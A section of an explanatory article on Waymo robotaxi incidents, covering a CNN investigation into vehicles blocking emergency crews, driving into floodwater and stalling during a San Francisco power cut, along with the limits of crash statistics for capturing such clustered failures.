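### Blocked emergency crews and the CNN investigation

A CNN investigation published in June 2026 found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians or cyclists, drawing on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. According to Maxwell's summary, it documented hundreds of incidents, including cars allegedly entering construction zones, getting in the way of emergency crews or driving into flooded streets. One passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several such incidents, and in May it suspended freeway service in four areas while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones.

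In Austin, officials said that five Waymos blocked first responders during the mass shooting in March, according to the headline of a local report that Maxwell links to, though the best-known video showed only one. Police officers in San Francisco often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's operators have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who wouldn't get out, and responders sometimes found a drunk rider asleep in the back seat.

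None of this counts as a crash unless somebody gets hit, so a robotaxi that delays an ambulance by a minute doesn't affect the 94% figure. A collection of complaints, by contrast, includes allegations that no court has tested and leaves out the uneventful trips needed to calculate a rate. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had more than halved its emergency calls about passengers.

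Waymo is probably right about the fraction, but an average over all rides doesn't show how failures cluster. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped where they were at the same time, waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but they don't all stop at once for the same reason.
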